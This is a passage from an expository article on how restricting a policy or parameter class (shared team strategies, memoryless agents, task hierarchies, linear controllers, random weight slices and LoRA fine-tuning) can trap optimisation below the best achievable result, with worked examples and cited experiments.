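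Even when the best shared strategy is deterministic, it can be far from the best overall. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. If all choose a, the team earns 1. If exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, the team earns 1 + ε, for some ε > 0. Anything else earns 0. With a shared strategy, the most reliable way to get exactly one b is for each robot to choose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, which works only 39% of the time. So for ε below about 1.58, the best shared strategy is to always choose a, which earns 1, even though robots with different strategies could earn 1 + ε.

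With ε = 1, assigning roles would double the reward, but small steps in that direction lower the expected reward. If each robot leaves a with probability 0.01, the team loses its reward almost 10% of the time, while the chance that all ten leave at once is 10⁻²⁰. This subspace optimum is also a local optimum, and to escape it the robots all have to change their actions together.

### How often random games have unstable optima

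Emmons and colleagues measured how often symmetric optima are mixed, and so unstable under small joint changes, in games generated by a program called GAMUT. They generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. Finding the exact symmetric optimum is computationally hard, so they searched each game 20 times, ten with a standard local optimiser and ten with a model of how populations evolve, and kept the best result.

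In random games, between 36% and 60% of these optima were unstable, depending on the number of players and actions. None were unstable in coordination games, where the highest payoffs always go to teams whose members all take the same action.

These figures understate how often sharing a strategy lowers the best payoff, because a stable optimum can still be a subspace optimum. The generator for the random games draws an independent payoff for each combination of actions, regardless of which player takes which action. A shared strategy can guarantee the best combination only if all players take the same action in it. With five players and five actions, there are 126 combinations, and all players take the same action in only five of them. A better asymmetric profile therefore exists with probability 121/126, or 96%.

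| Players | Actions | Better asymmetric profile exists (calculated) | Symmetric optimum unstable (measured) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 36% |
| 2 | 5 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 86% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 67% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 | 96% | 47% |

In the smallest games the two percentages should be equal, and the three-point difference is well within the sampling error for 100 games. In the largest games, about half of the symmetric optima are stable against small changes but are not the best overall.

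These results don't show how often this happens in real teams, because the percentages depend on how the generator draws payoffs. A different generator could produce anything from 0%, as in the coordination games, to 100%, if every game resembled the taxis' problem. Emmons and colleagues also didn't report how much the teams would gain from asymmetric strategies.

Asymmetric play can improve the team's result, but the players have to coordinate it. If tiny errors give the taxis slightly different ideas of the payoff, each may come to prefer going to work, and if both act on this at once, the team's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. In the unstable random games, the worst such errors lowered the payoff by an average of 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game.

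The games were also matrix games, in which all players act once, at the same time. In principle, a matrix can represent a longer task by treating each complete plan as a single action, but random payoffs for such plans would look nothing like those of a real task. Emmons and colleagues suggest testing sequential tasks next. They add that their proof applies only if players can move a little probability onto any single action. Policies that draw actions from a bell curve, which are common in robotics, can't do this.

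### Shared policies in multi-agent learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and designers often give them all the same neural network. The agents can still behave differently if they observe different things. When their observations are identical, they have the same problem as the taxis.

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tested this with a game in which two agents score 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. This is the taxi game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Six existing methods scored 0 when each agent took its most probable action and 0.5 when the agents sampled their actions at random, as the theory predicts.

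Their own method scored 1. Each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the network then makes each agent ignore agents with lower numbers. The agents still share a policy, but they now have an input that tells them apart. The broadcasts in effect enlarge the full space, because the original taxis couldn't communicate. If two agents each draw k random bits, their numbers differ with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which exceeds 99.9% for ten bits.

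The randomness has to assign roles to the agents. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, the scores fell back to 0 and 0.5. Making the agents act in a fixed order also gave a score of 1, but someone has to set that order in advance.

The ranking added little where the environment already distinguished the agents. In a task where food kept reappearing at random places, the network did about as well without the ranking. In a simulated battle, the ranking reduced the win rate on the training scenario from 100% to 83%, but raised it from 0% to 50% on a larger battle that the agents had never seen. Patil and colleagues attribute this improvement to the structure of the ranking, though the result comes from a single pair of battles. Training also failed to converge when five agents all had to choose different actions, a task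 in which random play succeeds less than 4% of the time.

A shared policy can also be worth using despite the restriction because it is easier to learn. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared one shared policy with separate policies for 1,000 or 2,000 agents whose circumstances or preferences differed slightly. Agents learned 60% faster with the shared policy in a version of rock-paper-scissors and in a model of people deciding whether to isolate during an epidemic, and more than 95% faster in a simulation of 1,000 taxis.

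The shared policy also gave better results. Separate policies could have matched it by all being identical, but it was hard to get them to converge. In the taxi simulation, the shared policy also beat networks that received each taxi's identity as an extra input and could therefore have treated the taxis differently. Yardim and He prove that, under certain conditions, the error from ignoring the differences between agents is small if the differences are small and there are many agents. However, their agents compete, each with its own reward, so the experiments are evidence about the speed of learning, not about how much a team loses by sharing a policy.

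Symmetry can also be valuable when agents will have to work with unfamiliar partners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. The first two actions are symmetric because swapping their labels does not change the payoffs.

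Two agents trained together can learn to choose the same one of the first two actions and earn 2. If agents from many such pairs then play with strangers, half of the new pairs match and half clash, for an average of 0. The third action is the best choice that treats the first two alike, and it earns 1 with any partner who has also learned to choose it. It is a subspace optimum if the objective is the payoff with a training partner, but it is the best policy overall if the objective is the payoff with an independently trained partner and nothing favours either of the first two actions over the other.

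Forkel and colleagues encourage symmetric policies by adding a bonus for random behaviour during training. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. They tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. In two-player games, agents trained with a small bonus averaged 24.51 with their training partners, but only 15.45 with partners from other training runs. With a bonus five times as large, the averages were 24.48 and 24.45. Each average is based on only four training runs.

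They also prove that if an idealised learner follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, a large enough bonus always leads it to the same symmetric policy. An earlier version of the paper also claimed this for noisy, finite steps, but they withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in the proof.

The bonus can also prevent agents from learning the best symmetric policy. In one of their examples, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is, winning 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without penalty, but strangers may not agree on what the light means. She can also show Bob the pet at a penalty, or end the game with a score of 1. When the penalty is 3, training with a large bonus leads her to show the pet, for a total of 7. When it is 8, showing the pet could still earn 2, but the bonus makes Bob's guesses so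 erratic during training that showing him the pet earns less than 1 on average, so Alice learns to end the game.

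## Restrictions built into an agent's design

Requiring all taxis to follow the same strategy restricts a team, but designers also restrict single agents, for example by giving them no memory, splitting their task into fixed parts or allowing only simple formulas. A design's *policy class* is the set of policies it permits, and training can find only policies in that set.

### An agent without memory

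*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an environment with two states that look identical to the agent. Action A is correct in one state and action B in the other. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves it in the same state.

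An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once. It then stays in the state where A is wrong and loses R at every step. Always choosing B is just as bad.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses A with probability p at every step. In the long run, it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in the state where A is correct, and its average payoff per step is

−R(2p − 1)².

This is highest at p = 0.5, where the agent tosses a fair coin and averages 0. The coin toss is therefore the best *memoryless* policy, meaning a policy that depends only on the agent's current observation.

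With one bit of memory, the agent can do much better by storing its last action and then doing the opposite. A correct action moves the agent to the state where the opposite action is correct, and a wrong action leaves it in the same state, where the opposite action is also correct. Alternating therefore earns R at every step after the first.

So the coin toss is a subspace optimum, and a small step out of the memoryless class helps. An agent that switches actions with probability q averages R(2q − 1), so switching 60% of the time earns 0.2R. The gain is proportional to the size of the change, rather than to its square as it was for a small joint change with the two interchangeable taxis. A short trial could therefore reveal the gain.

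Singh and colleagues measure success by a *discounted* total, in which a payoff t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 10R, one that alternates actions earns at least 8R, one that tosses a coin earns 0 on average, and one that always takes the same action earns at most −8R. The gaps grow in proportion to R, so they can be arbitrarily large. But if γ is below 0.5, an agent that always takes the same action and starts in the right state earns more than the coin-tosser's average, because the first payoff outweighs all the later losses.

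When an agent can see the state and there are finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. Designers can then leave out memory and randomness without reducing the best achievable performance. If two states look the same to the agent, however, limiting it to one fixed action per observation can rule out the best policies.

Singh and colleagues nevertheless recommend memoryless policies, provided they can be random. Methods that estimate the hidden state often have to assume that the number of states is known in advance, and they can require a lot of data and computation. *Learning Policies with External Memory* also reports that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many such environments, but it cites Littman's proof that finding the best one is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every large problem of this kind, so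 a smaller policy class is not necessarily easy to search.

### A task divided into subtasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) studies agents whose programmers divide a task into subtasks. In one example, a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid must fetch and deliver a passenger. Both jobs involve driving to a given place, and the best route doesn't depend on whether the passenger is on board. The taxi can therefore learn how to drive to a place once and use that skill for both jobs.

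Dietterich distinguishes two standards for such agents:

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.
- In a *recursively optimal* policy, every subtask is solved as well as possible by its own measure of reward, given how the subtasks below it behave.

A small maze shows the difference. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one, with a penalty of 1 per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal.

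The subtask of leaving the room ends at either door, so its best solution is to go to the nearer one. A robot that is 1 move from the lower door and 3 from the upper one therefore leaves by the lower door and needs 7 moves in total, although leaving by the upper door would take only 5. The policy is recursively optimal because it solves each subtask in the best way when that subtask is considered by itself, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

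The robot makes two extra moves because the first subtask has the wrong objective, which counts moves only as far as the door. The hierarchy itself allows a policy that always uses the upper door. Changing how the robot leaves the left room would be enough to fix the problem, whereas in the team games the players all shared the right objective and got stuck because none of them could improve the result alone.

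The programmer can fix the objective by adding a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower one, but finding those numbers requires solving the right-hand room first. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them after each attempt. It eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve all the subtasks repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning the undivided task.

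A poorly chosen subtask can also prevent the robot from ever finishing. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the right-hand subtask end when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in that room, a door is closer than the goal. So the robot leaves by the nearest door, leaves the left room again, and repeats this forever.

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets the agent solve each subtask without knowing what the solution will be used for. In his experiments, agents that also ignored irrelevant details within each subtask learned much faster than agents without a hierarchy. After training, an agent can use what it has learned to depart from the hierarchy, choosing the basic action that looks best at every step rather than finishing each subtask it starts. Dietterich found that this often improves performance enough to justify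 the extra learning it requires.

### Controllers limited to linear rules

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which two controllers do badly if their rules have to be linear. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) gives the standard version. A number x is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One controller, the mover, sees x and may shift it to a new value u, incurring a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. The other, the guesser, sees u only through random noise with standard deviation 1 and has to guess u, incurring a penalty equal to the square of its error. The objective is minus the expected total penalty.

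A linear rule here multiplies its input by a constant. When a single controller remembers everything it has seen, linear rules are optimal for problems with this kind of cost and noise. Witsenhausen showed that they need not be optimal when the guesser doesn't know what the mover saw.

The standard benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5, a setting that *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) describes as the most studied. If the mover does nothing, the guesser can keep the expected cost to 0.9615. If the mover shifts every number to 0, the guesser makes no errors, but the shifts bring the expected cost to 1. In the best linear design, both controllers multiply their input by about 0.958, and the total is 0.96. Some published tables give 0.961852, which is slightly too high. A multiplier of about 0.042 also gives 0.96, and the values in between are worse, so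 even the linear class has two separate optima.

Witsenhausen's nonlinear design moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The two values are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so the guesser almost never confuses them. The total cost is about 0.404, nearly all of it from the shifts. Designs with more than two values need smaller shifts. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reported a cost of 0.16692462, then the lowest known and about 83% below that of the best linear design. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Shih-Hao Tseng) credits a local search algorithm with the best results known.

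Neither controller could have discovered this alone. If the mover multiplies x by a constant, u still follows a bell curve, and the guesser's best reply of any kind is linear. If the guesser uses a linear rule with multiplier b, the mover's expected cost for a given x is

k²(u − x)² + (1 − b)²u² + b²,

which is lowest when u is a fixed multiple of x. The best linear pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if each controller may use any rule at all. Moving numbers to a few separate levels pays off only if the guesser expects it.

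Restricting the controllers to linear rules can do much more harm than in the benchmark. With k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear design has a loss of 0.9999. If both controllers round to the nearest multiple of ten, the shifts add about 0.0008 to the loss and the guesser's rare mistakes add about 0.0001, so the total is more than 1,000 times lower. Lu and Li credit Mitter and Sahai with showing that the ratio of linear to nonlinear loss can be arbitrarily large. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, found arbitrarily large ratios without the bell curve too, both when the noise is bounded and when an adversary chooses the disturbance.

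According to Lu and Li, linear rules are the best of all rules for every positive k if σ is at most 0.5. For larger σ, they are the best only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, almost ten times the benchmark's k. So linear rules are optimal when x varies little compared with the noise, or when shifting x is heavily penalized.

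Lu and Li also searched for better nonlinear designs at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found 39 improvements, all below the threshold. The search could have missed improvements at higher values of k, so the claim about those values depends on their proof, which appeared only in October 2026.

They also prove that, below the threshold, the ratio u/x under an optimal rule does not converge as x grows, so no design with a finite number of levels can be optimal. The proof doesn't establish how far such designs fall short, and they may still come extremely close to the optimum.

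### When a restricted class is harmless

Linear rules do work for a single controller that sees the whole state at every step. Bhandari and Russo (2019) explain why in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, using *policy improvement*. This means replacing any policy π with one that takes, in each state, the action that would be best if the agent took it once and then went back to following π. The new policy is at least as good as π in every state, and better in some unless π is already optimal.

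A policy class is *closed under policy improvement* if, for every policy in the class, it also contains an improved policy of this kind. Bhandari and Russo prove that a search by small steps then has no false peaks to stop at, provided that

- the payoffs change smoothly with the policy,
- the one-step problem of choosing an improved policy has no false peaks, and
- the agent's starting states cover every part of the environment that matters under an optimal policy.

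The proof shows that some small change within the class improves any policy that isn't optimal:

1. Suppose π is in the class but isn't optimal. Using the improved policy for one step and π afterwards gives a higher payoff, averaged over the states that π visits.
2. Because the class is closed, it contains the improved policy. So π isn't the best solution to the one-step problem within the class. That problem has no false peaks, so some small change to π within the class raises the one-step payoff.
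3. By a result called the policy gradient theorem, the slope of the total payoff at π equals the slope of this one-step payoff. The same small change therefore raises the total payoff too.

For the single linear controller, the one-step cost is a quadratic function of the action, and the best action is a linear function of the state. Improving a linear policy therefore gives another linear policy. The total payoff isn't concave, but every local maximum is a global maximum. The class of all random policies is also closed under improvement when the agent sees the state and there are finitely many states and actions.

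It isn't enough for the class to contain an optimal policy. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. If the agent cares enough about the future (γ above 0.5), it should go right and stay there. Now suppose the policy has to choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states. Over a long run, the average payoff per step is

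−(1 − θ)(1 + 3θ).

The best choice, θ = 1, has an average payoff of 0 and is optimal overall. But the average is −1 at θ = 0 and falls to −1.33 at θ = 1/3 before rising, so a search that starts below 1/3 and takes small uphill steps ends at θ = 0, where the agent always goes left.

The class isn't closed, because near θ = 0 the improved policy stays put in both states, choosing left in the left state and right in the right state. If the policy can treat the states differently, the agent can first learn to stay on the right when it starts there, and then learn to move there from the left. For γ above 0.5, neither change lowers the discounted payoff at any point. At the end the agent chooses "right" in both states, so its policy is back in the original class. This makes θ = 0 a local subspace optimum in the 2020 post's sense.

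The memoryless agent's class isn't closed either. If the agent will toss coins from the next step on, its expected future payoff is 0 in both states, so the improved policy takes the correct action in each state. A memoryless agent can't do this because the states look the same. The class doesn't contain an optimal policy, but the average payoff −R(2p − 1)² has only one peak, so a search within the class finds its best policy, the coin toss, from any starting point.

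Giving the agent one bit of memory to store its last action solves this. After the first step, the agent can tell which state it is in from that action, so the class of all policies that depend on the last action is closed. A search that starts from the coin toss will then end at alternation.

Witsenhausen's problem shows why the theorem needs a single decision-maker who sees the state. Each controller's best reply to a linear rule is linear, so starting from linear rules and improving one controller at a time produces only linear rules. But the best linear pair can be far from optimal, because a better design requires changing both controllers together.

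Bhandari and Russo also give results under weaker conditions. If the task has a fixed number of steps and the agent can use a separate policy for each, they show that the class only needs to contain an optimal policy, under somewhat different technical conditions. If a class is almost closed, they can bound how far a stopping point falls short of the optimum. But checking closure requires a good model of the environment, and people often use these search methods because they don't have one.

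### The best program for a given machine

A restriction may also come from the hardware. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) treats an agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has observed so far to its next action. A *perfectly rational* agent has the best of all such functions. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program for its machine, taking into account the time the program needs. If no program on the machine can match perfect rationality, the function that the bounded-optimal program implements is a subspace optimum in the space of all such functions.

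Russell and Subramanian argue that an agent should count as a success if it does as well as its design allows. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. Having the program first choose which lines to search doesn't remove the problem, because choosing takes time too. They conclude that designers should compare whole programs, since designers control the program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, and at least one of these must have the best expected tournament results.

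They also find bounded-optimal programs for simple tasks, such as sorting each letter before the next one arrives. In one example, three decision rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, and when it does, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished. Running the rules from lowest to highest quality gives an expected quality of 0.25. Running only the 5-second rule gives the same expected quality, and no other sequence does better.

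An obvious reply is that someone could change the machine. The same example shows how much this might gain:

| Machine | Program | Expected quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original | 0.5 rule alone (bounded-optimal) | 0.25 |
| original speed, runs all rules at once | all three rules | 0.37 |
| twice as fast | 0.5 rule alone | 0.375 |
| twice as fast | 0.7 rule alone (bounded-optimal) | 0.455 |

The 0.7 rule alone would score only 0.21 on the original machine. Someone who bought the faster machine but kept the old program would get about three-fifths of the available improvement.

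As with the cheap mass-produced component, whether 0.25 is a subspace optimum depends on who is choosing. It is for a manager who can buy another machine, but not for a programmer who has to use the original. Russell and Subramanian call their standard "machine-dependent", and their formula for a program's value includes the machine, so the manager can use it to find the best program for each machine and then subtract the machine's price from that program's value.

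The disagreement is more serious when people treat a limit as fixed without checking whether it is. No one can build a machine that plays perfect chess by searching every line to the end, so falling short of that isn't a design failure. But the memoryless agent would gain R per step from one bit of memory. A designer who could easily add that bit has little reason to settle for the coin toss, even if it is the best memoryless policy.

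The best policy in a class is not necessarily bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best of all the programs its machine can run, and a designer's policy class usually contains only some of them. A computer that can make random choices for the memoryless agent almost certainly has a spare bit of memory, and a processor that can multiply x by 0.958 can also round it. In those cases the restriction comes from the designer's choice of class. An agent stuck at θ = 0 and a robot that leaves by the wrong door are not bounded-optimal either, because the same machine could run a better policy from the same class.

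## Neural networks trained under a restriction

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers, its *weights*. Training adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a measure of error on a set of examples, so the objective is minus the loss. Researchers can estimate how much a restriction raises the lowest possible loss by training the same network twice on the same examples, once with every weight free and once with the weights confined to a restricted set, and comparing the losses. Neither run is certain to reach the best point in its set, so part of the difference may come from a poor search.

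### Random slices

Suppose a network has a million weights, but a researcher lets training adjust only 500 numbers. Raising one of these numbers shifts all million weights at once, each by its own fixed random amount. In symbols, the weights are

w = w₀ + Az,

where w₀ is the starting point, z is the list of d adjustable numbers, and A is a random matrix that stays the same throughout training. The weights that training can reach form a flat d-dimensional slice through w₀. Nobody chose the slice for its usefulness, so one might expect training to fail unless d is close to a million.

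In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) studied a network of 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Training just 750 adjustable numbers was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured how often training within a random slice of the weight space reached a target accuracy. They trained image classifiers with about 20,000 to 270,000 weights, using several random slices for each number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the success rate jumped from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. Higher accuracy targets required more dimensions. For demanding targets, training all the weights for a few steps before placing the slice reduced the number required.

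A simple case shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose a network performs well exactly when 100 particular linear combinations of its weights have specific values. Finding a good point in the slice then means solving 100 linear equations in d unknowns. A random slice almost always contains a solution when d = 100 and almost never does when d = 99, regardless of the total number of weights.

Real networks tolerate small errors, so the region of good weights has some width in every direction. Larsen and colleagues show that the threshold depends on how large this region looks from w₀. It looks larger from closer up, which explains why a head start helps.

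Could someone predict the threshold without trying many values of d? Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, do so by treating the objective near a solution as quadratic. Let λᵢ be the curvature in direction i, and let Δᵢ be the distance from the start to the solution in that direction. At the start, the objective is ½ Σ λᵢΔᵢ² below its maximum. The best point in a random d-dimensional slice falls short by about

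½ Σ λᵢΔᵢ² · κ/(λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the number that makes Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) equal to d.

As d grows, κ shrinks. A direction with curvature far above κ takes up almost one of the d dimensions and loses most of its shortfall, while a direction with curvature far below κ takes up almost none and keeps nearly all of its shortfall. So the best point in a random slice mostly corrects errors in the steep directions, where they matter most, even though the slice is chosen without regard to curvature.

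If 128 directions have the same curvature and the rest are flat, the formula makes the shortfall proportional to 1 − d/128, so removing 90% of it takes 0.9 × 128 = 115.2 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues predicted this value for a simulated objective of this kind. They measured 114.5, 114.3 and 114.4 when the full space had 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 dimensions.

Earlier theory, including a bound by Larsen and colleagues, used only the curvatures and the distance to the solution. The new formula also uses the direction to the solution. In simulations that held the curvatures and distance fixed, turning the solution towards the steepest direction changed the required number of dimensions by a factor of up to 37.

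Cheng and colleagues then measured the curvatures of trained networks and built a quadratic model of each network's loss. The table gives the number of dimensions at which half of all random slices reach the target. The last column shows results from actual training, given as a range where different kinds of random map produced different results.

| Network | Weights | Predicted | Measured on the quadratic model | Predicted without the solution's direction | Measured in actual training |
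| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small digit classifier | 6,634 | 1,480 | 1,478 | 998 | 939 to 1,195 |
| larger digit classifier | 109,386 | 152 | 151 | 7 | not tested |
| image classifier | 19,466 | 435 | 431 | 91 | 3,072 to 6,144 |

In all six cases they tried, including three that started from a partly trained network, the prediction was within 0.91% of the value measured on the quadratic model. This is strong evidence that the formula describes quadratic functions well. The formula is much less accurate as a forecast of training, since the image classifier needed 7 to 14 times as many dimensions as its quadratic model. One reason is that training may not find a good point even when the slice contains one. When Cheng and colleagues replaced one standard training method with another, the image classifier needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions, although the slices were just as good.

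The formula also requires the solution's location. Full training would find it but would make the restricted run pointless, so in practice researchers have to estimate it from a short trial run or a related task.

The threshold also depends on how well the unrestricted network is trained, because that run sets the target. If it is poorly trained, a severe restriction can appear harmless. In a network with 11 million weights, slices of about 6,000 dimensions were enough to match the first unrestricted run. Cheng and colleagues then repeated that run with training settings closer to those used for the slices, and its loss fell so much that no slice in the original experiment could match it.

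Another comparison, with the same network and matched settings, measured accuracy separately on training images and new ones. With 45,000 training images, full training classified 98.89% of them correctly, and training restricted to a slice of about a million dimensions classified 96.33% correctly. On new images, restricted training scored 90.33% and full training 89.95%. Cheng and colleagues treat this small lead of 0.38 points as a tie. But the comparison shows that a test score depends on both how well the search fits the training examples and how well the result carries over to new ones, and that a restriction can worsen the first while improving the second.

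### Low-rank fine-tuning

Developers rarely use random slices, but they restrict training in a related way when they *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task. Cheng and colleagues found that a small pretrained language model needed a slice with only about 0.5% as many dimensions as the weights that training could change, compared with 14% to 32% for the two small networks trained from scratch. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks and targets differed, but a pretrained model does seem to start close to good solutions.

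The most widely used restriction is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A model stores many of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA to it, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B has 8 columns, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The number of columns in B, written r, limits the *rank* of BA, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. LoRA can reach every change to W of rank r or less and no others. Unlike a random slice, this set is curved. The point halfway between two points of a slice is always in the slice, but the 2×2 matrices

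(1 0; 0 0) and (0 0; 0 1),

written with a semicolon between rows, both have rank 1, while the matrix halfway between them, (0.5 0; 0 0.5), has rank 2.

A matrix (a b; c e) has rank 1 or less exactly when ae = bc. The entries a, b and c can change freely near (10 0; 0 0), but e must equal bc/a. Raising b and c by 0.1 each raises e by only 0.001, so LoRA can't change e to first order at this point.

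Suppose the best change to W is (10 0; 0 10) and the objective is minus the sum of the squared errors in the four entries. No rank-1 change does better than (10 0; 0 0), where the objective is −100. The slopes in a, b and c are zero there, but the slope in e is 20, so this is a subspace optimum with a normal gradient of 20. The curvature is 2 in every direction, so the earlier bounds on the total gain are equal, and the gain is exactly 20²/(2 × 2) = 100.

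*Parameter-Efficient Subspace Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Ye and Chen, 2026) gives the general version, in which the target has r + 1 tens on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A change of rank r can match all but one of the tens, so with r = 8, LoRA misses one-ninth of the target's total squared size. Replacing the tens with a larger number c raises the shortfall to c², so there is no limit to how much worse the best low-rank change can be. One more column in B would remove the shortfall.

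### Adding the normal gradient back

In *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would help to also move W in directions that LoRA can't follow. At each training step, they computed the gradient for the whole matrix W and removed the part that small changes in A and B could reproduce, leaving the normal gradient. They then updated A and B as usual and moved W along the normal gradient. In the 2×2 example, this update to W would raise e directly.

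They compared this method with ordinary LoRA and with full fine-tuning on language, mathematics and image tasks, using r = 8 throughout. The table gives average test scores.

| Model and tests | LoRA | LoRA with normal gradient | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-Base, six language tasks | 83.44 | 85.26 | 85.20 |
| RoBERTa-Large, six language tasks | 86.64 | 88.71 | 88.63 |
| Llama-3-8B, six mathematics tasks | 67.51 | 70.01 | 70.63 |
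| Gemma-7B, eight commonsense tasks | 83.40 | 85.15 | 85.70 |
| ViT-Base, eight image tasks | 84.72 | 86.79 | 86.43 |
| ViT-Large, eight image tasks | 86.74 | 89.20 | 89.08 |

The addition closes most or all of the gap in every row. To check whether any extra update to W would do as well, Ouyang and colleagues also tried two alternatives on the language tasks. Adding the full gradient scored 0.59 points lower than adding the normal gradient on the smaller RoBERTa and 1.40 points lower on the larger one. Adding only the part of the gradient that A and B could already follow made the smaller model worse than ordinary LoRA and barely improved the larger one. The benefit therefore seems to come from the directions that A and B could not follow.

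It is less clear that LoRA had been stuck at a subspace optimum. The method adds the normal gradient from the first step, long before ordinary LoRA would have stopped improving, and a nonzero normal gradient at that stage does not show that LoRA is stuck. The directions A and B can follow change as A and B change, so a direction that is unavailable at one step may become available later. Even within one step, LoRA can move slightly along the normal gradient, as it did when e rose by 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues prove that this movement is at most proportional to the square of the step's size. A more direct test would train LoRA until it stopped improving and only then release W.

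Once W can move, the total change can have any rank, so the new method searches the same full space as full fine-tuning. Yet full fine-tuning scores slightly lower in four of the six rows. Since it could in principle reach every point that the new method reaches, the cause must be a difference in how the two methods search, a difference in how well their solutions carry over to new examples, or chance. The same three causes may account for part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

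### Why LoRA sometimes matches full fine-tuning

Other researchers have found little or no gap. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares losses rather than task scores. It reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if every layer of the network had its own A and B, including the large layers outside the attention mechanism, and if the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step, was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too large for the number of weights it could adjust. It also tolerated averaging each step over a large batch of examples less well than full fine-tuning did.

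The limit on data is expected when the search is restricted. A low-rank matrix may represent the change required by a small dataset well, but a large dataset requires more than the matrix can hold. The learning rate does not affect which points LoRA can reach, so if a better learning rate closes a gap, the restricted set already contained good enough points and the first search failed to find them.

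In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, each with 400 million weights, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They repeated most runs 15 times with different random seeds. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning led restricted training by 2 to 3 percentage points. For one model, they then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, and the gap closed. They didn't run this search for the other model.

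Their second result supports the same conclusion. When they trained LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict, its accuracy rose by 4 points, enough to close the gap at the original learning rates. Training it to write a sentence of the same length with no content did not raise accuracy. The model gives its verdict before it writes the reason, so the reason can't help it at test time and can only have led training to different weights. The low-rank set also contained those weights when LoRA was trained without reasons, so the restriction to that set can't have been what limited accuracy.

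Lou and colleagues provide similar evidence from school-level mathematics problems, although they draw a different lesson from it. Their method periodically merges BA into W and starts a new BA along the main directions of the current full gradient, so the total change can exceed rank r. An 8-billion-weight Llama model trained this way with r = 8 solved 77.79% of the problems, compared with 70.64% for ordinary LoRA. But the model solved 77.71% when trained with LoRA-One, which uses the full gradient only once, to choose starting values for A and B, and then trains them within the usual restriction. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without leaving the low-rank set.

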